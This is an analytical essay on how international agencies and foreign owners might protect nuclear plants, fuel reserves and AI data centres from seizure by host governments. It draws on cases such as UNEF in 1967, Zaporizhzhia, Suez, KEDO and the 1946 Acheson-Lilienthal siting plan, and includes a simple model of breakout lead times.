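Foreign soldiers normally need the host state's permission to be on its territory, and the UN usually gets it through an agreement with the government. The treaty creating an agency could grant this permission in advance and forbid the host to withdraw it. A host that expelled the agency's guards would then break the treaty. But a breach of treaty does not by itself give other states a right to use force, so the guards would still need another legal ground for fighting the host's army.

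Self-defence partly justifies the use of force by an agency's guards. Dag Hammarskjöld, then the UN Secretary-General, wrote in 1958 that UN soldiers may never start the shooting but may fire back if attacked, including when someone tries to force them from positions they hold under orders. In 1973 the UN extended the principle to forcible attempts to stop a mission from doing its work. Guards at a plant could rely on these rules against a mob, a militia or a rebellious army unit. The rules offer a weaker justification against the government itself, because they assume that the guards have a right to be where they are.

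Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to authorise military force without the host's consent once it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Council can also use these powers to place a mission in a country and forbid the government to expel it. In 1991 it set up such a mission to observe the border between Iraq and Kuwait, and stated that only the Council could end it. Iraq accepted this, but it had just lost a war. The Council has no army to enforce such an order, because no state ever signed the agreements that were to supply one. It has to ask states to volunteer troops, and any permanent member can veto the request.

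### Egypt sends the UN away, 1967

The UN Emergency Force (UNEF) went to Egypt in November 1956, after Israel, Britain and France invaded. The General Assembly created UNEF but cannot order a state to accept troops, so the force depended on Egypt's consent. Israel refused to allow UNEF on its side of the border. For ten years the force patrolled the Egyptian side, and the border stayed fairly quiet.

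Hammarskjöld had foreseen that Egypt might change its mind. In 1956 he obtained a declaration that Egypt would be guided by good faith in its acceptance of the force. In a private memorandum the following year, he took this to mean that Egypt should not send the troops home before they had finished their task.

On the evening of 16 May 1967 the Egyptian chief of staff asked UNEF's commander to pull his men back from the border. U Thant, Hammarskjöld's successor, answered that UNEF could not step aside to let the two armies face each other, and that he would treat any such request as a request for complete withdrawal. Egypt requested complete withdrawal on 18 May, and he agreed the same day. He did not regard the old memorandum as binding on Egypt. By then Egyptian soldiers had reached the UN posts and passed some of them. UNEF had about 3,400 lightly armed soldiers spread along a desert frontier.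 India and Yugoslavia, which supplied a large share of them, also supported Egypt's right to send the force away.

A few days later President Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. On 5 June Israel attacked, before all of UNEF had left. Fifteen UN soldiers died in the fighting, and none of their governments entered the war.

Two years earlier Marshall had criticised the writer William Frye for imagining a UN force that would prevail because of its arm bands rather than its weapons. Marshall thought Frye had generalised from the single case of UNEF. The events of May 1967 supported his criticism, although UNEF had helped to keep the peace for a decade while Egypt wanted it there. UNEF had no plant to hold, and its soldiers had no orders to resist. A Chapter VII mandate would have put Egypt in the wrong legally, but it would not have given U Thant more than the 3,400 men he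 had.

UNEF's departure also served as the kind of alarm the consultants of 1946 had hoped for, because everyone could see that the UN had gone. Within three weeks Israel, which shared the border and believed its survival was at stake, had responded with force, but the UN as a body did nothing to reverse the expulsion.

### Zaporizhzhia since 2022

Russia's army was the first to capture a large working nuclear power station when it took the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, which has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. Russian forces seized it in the first weeks of the February 2022 invasion, according to Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). Ukrainian guards fought them at the gate and lost. The IAEA had inspected the plant's nuclear material for years but had no part in defending it. Its permanent team arrived only in September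 2022, after Russian soldiers had controlled the plant for six months.

In September 2024, the IAEA General Conference called on Russia to return the plant to the Ukrainian authorities and, until then, to give the agency's team unrestricted and timely access (IAEA 2025). Russia has kept the plant. The agency has also insisted that nobody restart a reactor while the plant's safety remains in jeopardy. In November 2024 it reported that all six reactors were in cold shutdown, and two years later the plant was still producing no electricity. That is the result the agency wanted, although the shortage of secure power lines and the fighting nearby give Russia its own reasons to leave the reactors off.

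A reactor that is shut down still needs electricity to keep its fuel cool. Before the war, ten high-voltage lines could supply the Zaporizhzhia plant. The main remaining line had been out of service since March 2026 when the plant lost its last working line on 25 November. Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reports that this was the 28th loss of outside power during the conflict, and that diesel generators took over. Fuel for the generators had also become a worry. The plant reported receiving 100 tonnes of diesel around the start of December, apparently its first delivery since March.

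On 5 December the IAEA secured a ninth local ceasefire so that crews could repair the line. Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026) reports that Alexey Likhachev, head of Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom, said his operators were working with Ukrainian specialists. An earlier ceasefire had ended an 18-day outage, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026). These truces may have prevented a serious accident. The IAEA could arrange them because both governments want the fuel to stay cool. It has had no comparable success over who controls the plant, where they want opposite things.

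Russia is an occupier here, not the host, and a host would find seizure easier in two respects. Ukraine, the host state, wants the IAEA there and wants the plant back, whereas no local government would be asking for the agency's help if a host seized its own plant. Russia also had to fight its way in across a border, while a host's police may already be at the gate.

Other states also had less reason to intervene than if a country without nuclear weapons had taken the plant. Russia already had thousands of warheads and did not need the plant's fuel to make more, so foreign governments feared an accident rather than a new bomb. They also feared war with Russia, and although they armed Ukraine, none sent its own army to recover the plant. Their restraint is poor evidence of how they would treat a small country making its first weapon, but it is better evidence of how they would respond if a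 nuclear power seized an installation. That case matters for AI because the powers that host most of the world's leading AI data centres have nuclear weapons.

### A force that states would fear

A force that could defeat any host state on its own territory would be one that no state could resist, and a government might reasonably fear it more than it feared a neighbour that had seized a reactor. According to Marshall, the American plan of 1962 implied a Peace Force that no state could challenge, or cripple by withholding factories or supplies. The force would therefore need to control arms production as well as soldiers.

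Proposals for such forces included safeguards against control by a single country or commander. Clark and Sohn would have let no country supply more than 3 per cent of the troops, and would have barred citizens of the twelve most populous states from the top command. To prevent a commander from seizing power, Sohn wanted a committee of five or seven people in charge, preferably from small nations. Marshall objected that nobody had offered evidence that a committee could command an army in war, or that small countries could supply enough people with the experience to do it. He also doubted that such an army would hold together. Some writers pointed to the French Foreign Legion as a model of soldiers without a common homeland, but the Legion has French commanders and serves the French state. Even so, the French government disbanded the Legion's paratroop battalions in 1961 because it feared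 mutiny.

The objection is less convincing against a modest guard. Neighbours fear an army that can invade them. Infantry in bunkers around a reactor, with anti-tank missiles and no transport aircraft, would threaten only people who tried to enter the site. Many governments already accept larger foreign garrisons. Germany and Japan, for example, have hosted tens of thousands of American troops for decades. If the host state is small, such a guard and a few brigades to relieve it might be enough, and no great power would need to fear them. But if the host is a great power, the guard would need a relief force that could fight its way across a continent, which is the kind of army the critics fear.

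Disarmament would reduce the size of the relief force the agency needs. If every country kept only enough soldiers for internal order, a few international divisions could overcome any of them. But those divisions would be the strongest army in the world, and governments would have given up the means to resist them before knowing how their commanders would behave.

A great power could protect itself by keeping some control over the force. It could hold a veto on the force's use, put its own officers in key posts, or insist on a rule like Churchill's that a country's contingent never acts against that country. These controls would also help it stop the guard from acting at plants on its own territory. If it gave them up, the guard could defend those plants, but the great power would have to trust foreign commanders with its survival. The United States came closest to offering this in 1962,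 but its offer depended on all the major powers disarming together, which they never began to do.

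## What ownership and legal immunity are worth against a host government

A government that would never admit foreign soldiers may still sign a treaty under which a plant on its soil belongs to somebody else. Such promises are easy to make while relations are good, and governments have made many of them. After a seizure, they give the owner a legal claim and sometimes money, but they don't put its staff back in the control room. The consultants of 1946 hoped ownership would make a breach clear, and some promises do this much better than others.

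### What each protection gives the owner

The most basic protection is for an international body to own the material or the plant. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the European Atomic Energy Community owns the civil plutonium and enriched uranium in its member states, but the companies that hold the material may use it much as if it were theirs. Britain left Euratom in 2020, and its withdrawal agreement ended the Community's ownership of the material in Britain, including more than 100 tonnes of plutonium. Other governments had little reason to worry, because Britain left by agreement and had possessed nuclear weapons since the 1950s. But the plutonium stayed in the same stores with the same guards, so the change of owner made no difference to who could reach it.

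Legal title helps an owner more when the government that seized the property wants to sell it abroad. After Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company's fields in 1951, the company sued over a cargo of Iranian oil on the tanker Rose Mary, and a court in the British colony of Aden ruled that the oil still belonged to the company. Courts in Italy and Japan rejected similar claims. A government that seizes plutonium for its own bombs has no need to export it, so the owner would have no cargo to claim in a foreign court.

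Inviolable premises are places that the host's officials may not enter without permission. Embassies have this protection, and treaties extend it to the UN and the IAEA. In November 1979 Iranian militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's government endorsed the occupation. Within six weeks the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages, and the following May it ruled against Iran. The hostages came home in January 1981, after Algeria brokered a financial settlement, but the United States never recovered the building, even though the law was clearly on its side.

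An agency's property can also be immune from expropriation. International law normally lets a government take foreign property for a public purpose if it does not discriminate and pays compensation. But the IAEA's general agreement on privileges and immunities protects the agency's property from requisition, confiscation and expropriation, wherever it is and whoever holds it, so a host that took an IAEA plant would be in breach even if it offered a fair price. The agency cannot sue the host at the International Court of Justice, where only states can be parties, but it can ask for an advisory opinion that both sides have agreed to treat as decisive. When the UN used a similar procedure against Malaysia in 1998, the Court took almost nine months to answer, which is far longer than the breakout time of a large enrichment plant.

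A host-state agreement applies these general rules to one site. It sets out who may enter, who supplies the police and the electricity, what taxes the agency pays and how the arrangement ends. This detail makes it harder for a government to pass off a seizure as a misunderstanding. But if either side may terminate the agreement on notice, the host has a lawful way to get the site back.

Private owners rely on investment treaties, which let a foreign company bring a claim against the host before an international tribunal. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had no such treaty to rely on. Britain took up its case, but in 1952 the International Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, because the company's concession was a contract and not a treaty between states. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a law firm's briefing for investors, counts at least 2,608 investment agreements in force.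 Most of the bilateral agreements forbid expropriation without compensation, and expropriation can include the arbitrary withdrawal of a permit as well as physical seizure.

The usual remedy is money. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that represents such investors, warns that tribunals rarely order a state to reverse what it did. The Swedish company Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion over Germany's 2011 nuclear phase-out, and Germany settled for €1.425 billion in 2021. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which administers many of these cases, found that states had paid or settled in roughly 90 per cent of its damages awards whose outcome was known. If a state refuses to pay, the company has to find that state's commercial property abroad, because embassies and other official property are generally protected from seizure. The German businessman Franz Sedelmayer pursued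 Russian assets in several countries for over a decade and recovered part of his award.

The 90 per cent figure probably overstates the chance of payment for an owner whose plant a government has seized to make weapons. States pay largely because they want more foreign investment and cheap credit, and a government willing to break a control treaty has already accepted heavy losses of both. It could also argue that it acted to protect its own security. Many modern investment treaties contain a security exception, and some let the state judge for itself whether the exception applies.

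### Plants with several owners

Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, is the most successful multinational owner of sensitive nuclear plants. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created its framework in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities share the rest. A joint committee of the three governments supervises it and must decide the main questions unanimously. Urenco has a plant in each of the three countries and another in New Mexico.

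Each of these plants operates under the nuclear law of the country where it stands, and that country's police protect it. If the Dutch government occupied the plant at Almelo, the other owners would still have their shares, their own plants at home and a treaty the Dutch had broken, but no means of getting the Dutch out. The owners have never faced such a seizure, because the hosts are close allies that rely on one another for much of their security. Urenco's known failure was a leak in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, took home centrifuge designs that became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. A multinational project adds to this risk by giving more people from more countries a reason to be near the technology.

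Iran owned part of Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, but never received any enriched uranium from it. In the 1970s the Shah's government lent a billion dollars for Eurodif's plant at Tricastin in southern France and acquired an indirect 10 per cent share in the company, with a right to buy 10 per cent of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the French and Iranian governments disputed the contract and the loan until they reached a financial settlement in 1991. Iran's share did not secure it any uranium because the plant was in France and France decided who was supplied.

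In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, asked a group of experts from 26 countries whether arrangements like these could slow the spread of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, chaired the group. Its report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (IAEA INFCIRC/640, 2005), considers a breakout in which the host of a shared plant expels the foreign staff, ends its safeguards agreement by leaving the NPT, and runs the plant without international control.

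Pellaud's group thought a multinational staff would make secret diversion harder, because colleagues from other countries would be working alongside the host's engineers. Its proposals were weaker against a host that openly broke the agreement. The founding agreement could define violations in advance, specify who would judge them and list measures the partners could apply themselves, such as cutting off services. But the group conceded that these provisions would not fully serve their purpose unless the partners, the IAEA, the NPT's members and the Security Council responded with determination. This reliance on other states to act is close to the position of 1946, although violations would be better defined.

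Seizing a shared plant has greater political consequences for a government than seizing its own, because it injures each partner as well as offending the IAEA. Some of those partners may be neighbours or suppliers the government needs. However, sharing may place a plant in a country that had none, as the 1946 plan might have done. Some designs would reduce the danger of spreading the technology by supplying centrifuges in sealed units that the host's engineers cannot open and copy. The danger is smaller in a country that already has centrifuges, as Iran did.

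### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns very little that a government would want to seize. Its main holding is a reserve of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in north-eastern Kazakhstan. Countries can turn to the reserve as a last resort if a supplier cuts off their reactor fuel for political reasons, so they have one less excuse to build their own enrichment plants. The agency signed the host-state agreement in August 2015 and filled the reserve in 2019 with about 90 tonnes of uranium.

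According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*, the IAEA owns and controls the bank, Kazakhstan operates it, and Kazakh law governs its safety and security. The IAEA says the legal framework consists of the host-state agreement, a related technical agreement and a contract with the Ulba plant. Kazakhstan is also a party to the general agreement on the IAEA's privileges and immunities, according to the preamble to the host agreement, which the Kazakh legal site zakonpravo.kz reproduces. On paper, the uranium has almost every protection an international body can obtain, but Kazakh guards control access to it. The IAEA also needed a transit agreement with Russia to move the uranium in and out, so Kazakhstan's co-operation alone would not be enough to remove it.

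If Kazakhstan seized the bank, it would have enough uranium to yield something like a hundred significant quantities after further enrichment. The bank is safe mainly because Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant and has shown little interest in nuclear weapons since it gave up those it inherited from the Soviet Union. In 1994 it even let American specialists fly about 600 kg of weapons-usable uranium out of the same Ulba plant. The IAEA's immunities are useful because they would make a seizure a plain breach of treaty, but they would offer much less protection if the same 90 tonnes were stored beside a working centrifuge hall.

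### Where a shared plant for Iran would stand

Since the spring of 2025, negotiators have considered shared ownership as a way to settle the dispute over Iran's enrichment programme. Iran claims a right under the NPT to enrich uranium, and the United States wanted it to stop enriching. In talks that Oman mediated, officials discussed a regional consortium in which Iran and Arab states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would jointly own an enrichment plant and use the fuel in their reactors.

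The United States and Iran could both accept a consortium in name because they had different sites in mind for the plant. American officials wanted it outside Iran. According to press accounts of their offer at the end of May, Iran could keep enriching to a low level for a limited time while the partners set up the consortium. Iranian officials said a consortium was worth discussing only if enrichment continued in Iran. Some reports mentioned an island in the Gulf as a compromise, but that left open which country the island would belong to. Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, rejected the American offer on 4 June, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites nine days later.

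Location mattered so much because even a modest civilian plant would give its host a short breakout time. Fueling one large power reactor, like Iran's at Bushehr, takes roughly 100,000 separative work units a year. A plant with that capacity would, under ideal conditions, produce a significant quantity in about twenty days from natural uranium (5,400 ÷ 100,000 of a year), or five to six days from reactor fuel. If Iranian troops expelled the Saudi and Emirati engineers, their governments would know at once but would have less than three weeks to act. Iran would actually need longer, as would any host using a plant designed to make reactor fuel, though it has more experience than most countries in enriching to high levels.

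If the plant were across the Gulf, Iran would have only shares and a delivery contract, and Iranians remember how Eurodif ended. Another government would also gain physical control of the plant. The Emirates promised in a 2009 agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium on their territory, and would have to change that commitment to host it. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would quickly do the same. Moving the plant across the Gulf would ease Israel's most urgent worry about Iran but give it reason to worry about the new host.

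### The Suez Canal Company, 1956

No government has seized a multinational enrichment plant, so the nearest evidence comes from other foreign property. The Suez Canal Company had its headquarters in Paris, and the British government owned 44 per cent of its shares. On 26 July 1956, when the company's concession to run the canal had twelve years left, President Nasser announced in a speech in Alexandria that Egypt was nationalising the company. Egyptian teams took over its offices while he was still speaking.

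When Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company in 1956, he offered its shareholders the previous day's closing price on the Paris stock exchange. Britain and France argued that the company was international in character and that Egypt could not just take it. Egypt replied that the company was Egyptian and subject to Egyptian law, and an 1866 agreement supported this. Egypt also promised to keep the canal open to shipping. President Eisenhower thought a sovereign state could nationalise such property if it paid for it. Everyone could see the seizure, but the United States did not regard it as a clear offence. A treaty making the company's property immune from expropriation would have taken away Nasser's best legal argument.

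The British and French expected the Suez Canal to fail without foreign pilots, most of whom left in September 1956. Egypt kept it running with the pilots who stayed and new ones from several other countries. Britain, France and Israel then invaded, but American pressure forced them to withdraw. In 1958 Egypt agreed to pay the shareholders 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, and it finished paying within five years. The company's lawyers got its investors a good settlement but did not recover the canal, which Egypt still runs.

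### The abandoned reactor site in North Korea

The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) is a closer parallel, because governments created it to carry out an arms-control bargain. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. The United States, Japan and South Korea set up KEDO the next year to build the reactors at Kumho, on North Korea's east coast. A separate protocol gave KEDO and its staff legal immunities in North Korea.

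The bargain collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. When KEDO decided to suspend construction in late 2003, North Korea said it would not let KEDO remove its equipment and documents until North Korea was compensated for the unfinished reactors. The last workers left in January 2006. They left behind cranes, excavators and several hundred other vehicles and machines, worth about $45 million by South Korean estimates. KEDO formally ended the project that year and demanded payment for its losses, but North Korea has never paid.

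KEDO's members had spent about $1.5 billion, so the machinery was a small part of their loss, and none of them was likely to risk a war to recover it. The order of deliveries protected them better. Under the 1994 agreement, North Korea would receive the key nuclear components only after satisfying the IAEA about its past plutonium production, which it never did. When relations broke down, North Korea could take concrete, vehicles and building materials, but there was no reactor to seize. An international agency can take the same precaution while building a plant, but hardly once the plant is running.

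### AI data centres on foreign soil

Technology companies have begun to build large AI data centres abroad, mostly without any international body as owner. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes how two governments can claim authority over such a site: the host has jurisdiction over its territory, and the company's home government has jurisdiction over its nationals. The paper catalogues 775 data centre projects outside the United States, existing or planned by late 2024. American companies operated 18 per cent of these projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects meant for AI, the American share by value was 56 per cent. These shares are rough, because the researchers relied on public announcements and could not identify an operator for about half the projects.

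Washington can therefore give orders to the operators of a large part of the world's foreign-based computing power. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement power and on the company's co-operation. An order from Washington can stop a training run in Abu Dhabi while American staff run the machines. If the host seizes the site and deports those staff, nobody there will be left to carry out the order.

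The planned American–Emirati campus in Abu Dhabi gives an idea of how much computing power a host could seize. According to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, the agreement of May 2025 reportedly allowed the Emirates to buy the equivalent of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the other 400,000 for American operators. If each chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100 and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, one year's American share would perform about 3.5 × 10^20 operations a second and complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three days. The article, written before any of this existed, raised the possibility that Gulf governments might "even try to seize control of the chips" if AI became important enough to them.

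Having to pay compensation would not deter a rich host. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a typical 100-megawatt American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser who directs AI policy, is said to control $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth. A tribunal award for the full value of such a data centre would take less than 1 per cent of that sum.

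Research institutes in Washington have mostly studied milder forms of host pressure. Egan, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), worries that the Emirates might build enough computing power to stop needing the United States, and that China might get access to chips in the Gulf. She notes that the Emirates' rulers hold all executive, legislative and judicial power, and that the Saudi king can change an inconvenient law within weeks. A host-state agreement with either country would depend on the few people who might decide to break it. She would allow both countries large data centres with strong safeguards, but would keep the most advanced training in the United States or with its closest allies, naming Australia and Britain.

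Egan's precedent for a trusted host is Pine Gap, an intelligence station in central Australia that the American and Australian governments set up by treaty in 1966 and still staff together. The original treaty ran for ten years, after which either side could end it on a year's notice, so Australia had a way to remove the station without seizing it. The station has survived many changes of government in both countries because successive Australian governments wanted the alliance, and Egan's advice amounts to choosing hosts of that kind.

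Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that a host government can tax, regulate and inspect a data centre, and that a country with even a few per cent of the world's AI capacity could hurt others by threatening to switch it off. They add that the host does not automatically control the models trained there, and that any version it runs will fall behind without updates from the developer. These limits are a serious problem for a government that wants a lasting AI industry, but they matter less to one that wants a single dangerous system within months, especially if it can read the weights already on the machines. Yusuf Mahmood, a researcher at RAND, told Transformer that companies should expect weights to be "significantly harder" to secure abroad.

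Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists the risks as theft and sabotage, local laws that compel companies to hand over data or change their operations, long-term dependence on the host, and physical attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host can guarantee the physical safety of the machines. The paper, the first in a longer project, does not discuss seizure by the host. Its point about dependence is still relevant, because a company that cannot easily move its work elsewhere will tolerate a lot from the host before declaring a breach.

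Investment treaties protect only foreign investors, so they would not help the American companies that own most of the advanced AI computing in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing there. An American company would have to go to an American court, which has worked once in comparable circumstances. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, and he returned the mills at once. The owners recovered their mills because the government obeyed its own judges, whereas no foreign tribunal restored possession at Suez or Kumho. But the government held the mills throughout the appeals, and in 55 days a government holding 100,000 H100s could almost complete two runs of 10^26 operations.

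### Digital embassies

Some governments have proposed treating a data centre, or the data inside it, as though it were an embassy. Estonia did this in 2017, when it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important state records in a data centre there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search the Estonian part. Estonia wanted the records to survive a Russian attack on its territory. It keeps the originals at home, so it would lose only a backup if Luxembourg broke the agreement.

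CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* says Emirati and Saudi proposals for digital embassies help attract foreign AI projects to the Gulf. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let a foreign state have a data centre in the kingdom for its own use, with privileges set out in a bilateral agreement, or let a company run one under a foreign country's law. Just Security mentions a similar model for the Gulf deals, with stored data under American jurisdiction, but says it was unclear whether American officials had adopted it or whether the local partners would accept it.

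Such an agreement would settle most of the questions Brookings raises about ordinary times. A Saudi court could not order the operator to hand over a customer's files, and an official who entered without permission would be breaking a treaty. If the host seized the data centre, the agreement would make the seizure an injury to a foreign state rather than a commercial dispute over a company's property. Washington would find that harder to ignore than an unpaid arbitration award, and Riyadh could not defend it by offering to pay for the property. But Estonia keeps the originals of its data at home, and an AI data centre has no equivalent. Even if the American company kept another copy of its model in Virginia, the host would have the chips and whatever copy it could read from them.

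## Distributing installations so that no seizure gives an advantage

Neither guards nor legal title could keep a determined government out of an international plant, so the consultants of 1946 proposed building comparable plants in several countries to reduce the advantage of seizing one. If one government seized the plants on its soil, others could take over the plants on theirs and start making weapons too. The consultants called this a strategic balance and relied on it more than on any other protection.

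### The siting plan of 1946

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended a systematic plan for where to put the Authority's stockpiles, refineries, separation plants and reactors of every type. The consultants wanted the plan, which would probably be part of the Authority's charter, to protect members even if the Authority or the whole United Nations collapsed.

The US government's Acheson-Lilienthal Report acknowledged that as long as all the large plants were in the United States, other nations could rely for their security only on American good intentions or on secret projects of their own. Countries that feared the United States would feel safer only once the Authority ran similar plants within their borders.

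Plants that made bomb material would be distributed among countries to keep a balance between nations, though each host could choose the site within its borders. These plants also produced power, which the Authority could hand over to the host as electricity or steam. Power stations that burned denatured fuel could go to the highest bidder. Countries short of coal, oil and water power would bid more for them than countries with plenty of any of the three.

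Stocks were harder to balance than plants, because mines can only be located where there is ore. The consultants asked in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* which mines the Authority should work when the world did not need all of them, and how to keep stocks from growing too large in one nation and too small in another. They thought practical answers existed but did not work them out.

The balance would also take years to build. The consultants expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years in any case, and they assured American readers that the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition. If the plan broke down during those years, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* promised, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Even once the plan was in full operation, a seizure elsewhere would leave Americans time to prepare for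 atomic war "if we take over the available facilities". The consultants thought the timetable could be negotiated without affecting whether the finished system worked. But a Soviet leader deciding whether to join had to consider the years before it was finished, when only the United States would have plants to seize.

### Quotas and siting at the United Nations

American delegates took the idea to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949), the American proposals in the first report, of December 1946, dealt with the strategic location of the authority's property and with quotas for the sale or lease of its materials. In 1947 the Commission listed the principles for siting dangerous plants and stocks among the subjects for its second report.

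The Western majority made the most progress on ore. The second report proposed mining quotas that would deplete comparable deposits in different countries proportionately. A country with 10,000 tonnes of uranium in the ground would mine 200 tonnes for every 100 mined by a country with 5,000, so it would always have twice as much left. No government could save its own ore while the agency used up everyone else's. But the quotas did not determine which countries would hold the plutonium made from the ore.

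The Commission adopted the second report in September 1947, with the Soviet Union against and Poland abstaining, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947). When the General Assembly debated the plan a year later, one speaker complained that nobody had yet solved the location of plants or the distribution of quotas, according to United Nations minutes. The Assembly approved the plan on 4 November 1948 by 40 votes to 6. In its resolution, *Reports of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1948), it called the majority's proposals the "necessary basis" for effective control. Forty governments had therefore endorsed the system without settling the distribution of plants, which the consultants had called its real protection against seizure.

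Soviet-bloc delegates objected that the plan denied the sovereignty of states and that the agency could paralyse a country's economic development. They also feared that its inspectors would give American commanders a map of military targets in the Soviet Union. They wanted nations to keep their own plants and share raw materials and fuel by quota. Others had narrower objections, including El Salvador, which, according to United Nations records, refused to hand over every mineral containing atomic material because some had other important uses. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records that by 1949 the Commission's Working Committee had concluded that more discussion of the rejected proposals was useless.

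A siting plan would have been hard to agree on even without these quarrels, because governments disagreed about which countries should be balanced against each other. Putting an equal plant in each of the five permanent members of the Security Council would have given the Soviet Union one plant and its likely opponents four, since Chiang Kai-shek still governed China. To balance the two blocs, the agency would have had to put half the world's plants in the Soviet Union and its allies, which the US Congress would hardly have accepted.

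### A model of lead and response

Suppose that country A seizes its plant at time zero. Country B needs a response time L before it seizes its own. A then takes T_A to make its first weapon, and B takes T_B from the day of its own seizure. A finishes at T_A and B finishes at L + T_B, so

A's lead = L + T_B − T_A

If the two countries have equal plants and have prepared equally well, T_A equals T_B and A's lead is L. How much the lead matters depends on whether B starts before A finishes. The table compares the year promised in 1946 with a modern case in which A has an enrichment plant and a finished weapon design. In both cases, each plant yields two weapons a month once production starts.

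| | Long breakout | Short breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, both countries | 12 months | 1 month |
| B's response time | 1 month | 3 months |
| A's weapons when B seizes its plant | 0 | 4 |
| B's first weapon | month 13 | month 4 |
| A's weapons at that moment | 2 | 6 |

A gains very little if the breakout is long. B has been at work for eleven months before A has its first weapon, and after two years A has 24 weapons to B's 22. If the breakout is short, A has four weapons before B's soldiers reach their own plant, and A can threaten to bomb the plant if they enter it. B may then never start making weapons. The balance therefore holds only if L is shorter than T, and a centrifuge plant can make T very short.

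Unequal preparation can matter more than a slow response. If A secretly finishes its weapon design and cuts its breakout time from twelve months to six, its lead grows from one month to seven. If instead B's plant takes twice as long as A's, the lead is thirteen months. A siting plan can equalise the plants but not the secret work each government has done beforehand. The gap would have been wider still in the transition of 1946, since only the United States had bombs.

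The consultants' argument holds up better in the model when many countries have plants. If there are five equal hosts and the other four respond together, they make weapons four times as fast as A. With a response time of one month, their combined stock overtakes A's about forty days after A's first weapon. A government would see little point in a seizure if it believed that the other four would act together and that it could not stop them.

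### What balance costs the countries involved

A country with no plant cannot respond in this way. The consultants promised to end insecurity for "the major powers", and their scheme gave smaller states no plants of their own. In March 1946 Soviet troops were still occupying northern Iran, past the agreed deadline for their withdrawal. If the Soviet Union had seized an Authority plant, Iran's safety would have depended on whether the United States would make bombs and risk using them to defend Iran.

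Each new host also adds to the chance of a seizure. Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 5 per cent chance of attempting a seizure in a given decade, independently of the rest. With five hosts, the chance of at least one attempt is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95^5). The balance would have to reduce each host's chance to about 1 per cent to bring the total back to 5 per cent. This added risk looked acceptable in 1946 because the consultants assumed that other nations would soon build plants anyway. It looks much larger when the hosts are countries that would otherwise have had no plants.

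The balance also protects its members only if they are ready to break the regime themselves. After one seizure, the other hosts are supposed to occupy their own plants, which would leave the world with five weapons programmes instead of none. A false alarm could start the same sequence, for instance if neighbours misread a government's decision to send troops to protect a plant from rioters. A quick response reduces A's lead but leaves less time to find out what A is doing. In 1914 Germany declared war within two days of Russia's general mobilisation, partly because German generals thought they would lose the war if they waited. Governments that had agreed to seize their plants within a day of any suspicious movement would be in much the same position.

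The siting plan also has economic drawbacks. The separation plants of the 1940s used so much electricity that they were best built near cheap power, as Oak Ridge was near the dams of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Choosing sites for strategic reasons would put some plants where they cost more to run. It would also give each host a source of power that its industry would come to depend on, and the Authority could hardly shut such a plant down later to correct an imbalance. Duplicate plants also conflict with the consultants' wish to keep dangerous stocks small, because the Authority would need several production lines where one might have met the demand.

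### Data centres in third countries

Installations sited abroad can also serve as collateral against withdrawal from an agreement. In their notes on withdrawal from MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues mention moving key AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if the owner's country withdrew. The draft instead relies on the departing state to give up or disable its own chips during a notice period, whereas chips in a third country would be out of that state's reach from the start.

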